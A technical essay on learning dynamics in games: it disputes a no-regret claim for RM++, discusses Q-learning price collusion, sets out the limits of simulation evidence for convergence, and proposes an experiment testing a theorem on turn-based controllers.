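Kash and colleagues claim that RM++ is a no-regret algorithm and offer a proof, but the claim is false. Suppose that in every five rounds, one action has payoff 1 in four rounds and the other has payoff 1 in the fifth. RM++ settles on playing the first action with probability 2/3, which gives an average payoff of 0.6 per round, while always playing that action would give 0.8. RM++ did succeed in the keep/send game, but no general guarantee explains that result.

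In a further test, the players updated only the states they visited and chose a random action with probability 0.1. The two successful algorithms again converged, in 100 runs each. Kash and colleagues also tried a standard zero-sum soccer game, in which all six algorithms reached roughly the equilibrium payoffs on average. The evidence for convergence to a stationary equilibrium in general-sum games with several states thus comes from one game with two states and one set of payoffs. A natural next step would be to run the same algorithms on the random games of Zinkevich and colleagues that have no equilibrium without randomisation.

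Baudin and Laraki cite simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which ordinary Q-learners played a repeated pricing game, a kind of prisoner's dilemma. The sellers learned to collude, and their prices did not converge to the competitive level, which is the equilibrium of a single round. This is less surprising if the state includes the last round's prices, because Baudin and Laraki note that a strategy such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous action, is then a stationary equilibrium of a stochastic game. Whether learning "converges to equilibrium" in a simulation can therefore depend on what the experimenter counts as the state.

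### What a number of successful runs can establish

No number of simulations can show that learning converges with probability one. If 10 independent runs all converge, the failure probability could still be as high as 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. With 100 such runs, the upper limit is 3 per cent.

It is also hard to tell whether a run has converged. In Shapley's three-by-three game, a simulation that ends during one of the long stretches of repeated actions can look settled. When convergence is slow, a run that would eventually converge can look as if it never will. An experimenter who tried only the four-action version of the spiral game of Panageas and colleagues would badly underestimate how long the eight-action version takes to converge.

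### A test of the theorem for turn-based controllers

Sayin's paper on turn-based controllers contains no experiment, and the theorem doesn't need one. But the theorem leaves open how many times players must reach a position in the epoch before their beliefs there settle, and whether that number grows with the position's distance from the end of the epoch. A simulation could measure both.

The game with states Z and C would be a suitable test because it has both types of payoff. A run of 14,141 epochs has about 100 million rounds, in which the players reach each of the last 1,000 positions at least 13,142 times, about two thirds of those times at Z. The temperature could be 0.1, which is low enough for the coordination game to have three Nash distributions. I suggest using discount factors of both 0.5 and 0.9, because at 0.5 an error in a value halves each time it passes to an earlier round,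 which could hide a problem that would show at 0.9.

For each state and number m of rounds to come, the experimenter would calculate the true values of following the players' current beliefs from there to the end of the epoch. The distance to equilibrium is the total smoothed payoff that the players could gain by changing their strategies at that position alone. This distance is zero at every position with at most m rounds to come only if the beliefs form a Nash distribution of the finite game. The measure works whichever equilibrium the players have reached at C.

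Plotting this distance against the number of meetings, with one curve for each m, would answer the question. If the curves coincide, errors do not build up backward from the end of the epoch. If the curve shifts to the right with each additional round to come, the size of the shift measures how quickly the number of meetings needed grows. Repeating the runs with table steps of (c + 1)^(−0.6) and 1/(c + 1) after c meetings would show whether the relative speed of value and belief updates matters in practice.

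The experiment also needs a case where convergence should fail. In the version where both players jointly control the transition from Z, the stage game one round before the end becomes Shapley's game. At a temperature of 0.1, beliefs about the last round should still converge, but one round earlier, once the payoff table has settled, a small deviation from the even mixture should grow about twentyfold between the 10th and the 1,000th meeting. If the measured distance shrank there too, the measure or the program would be wrong.
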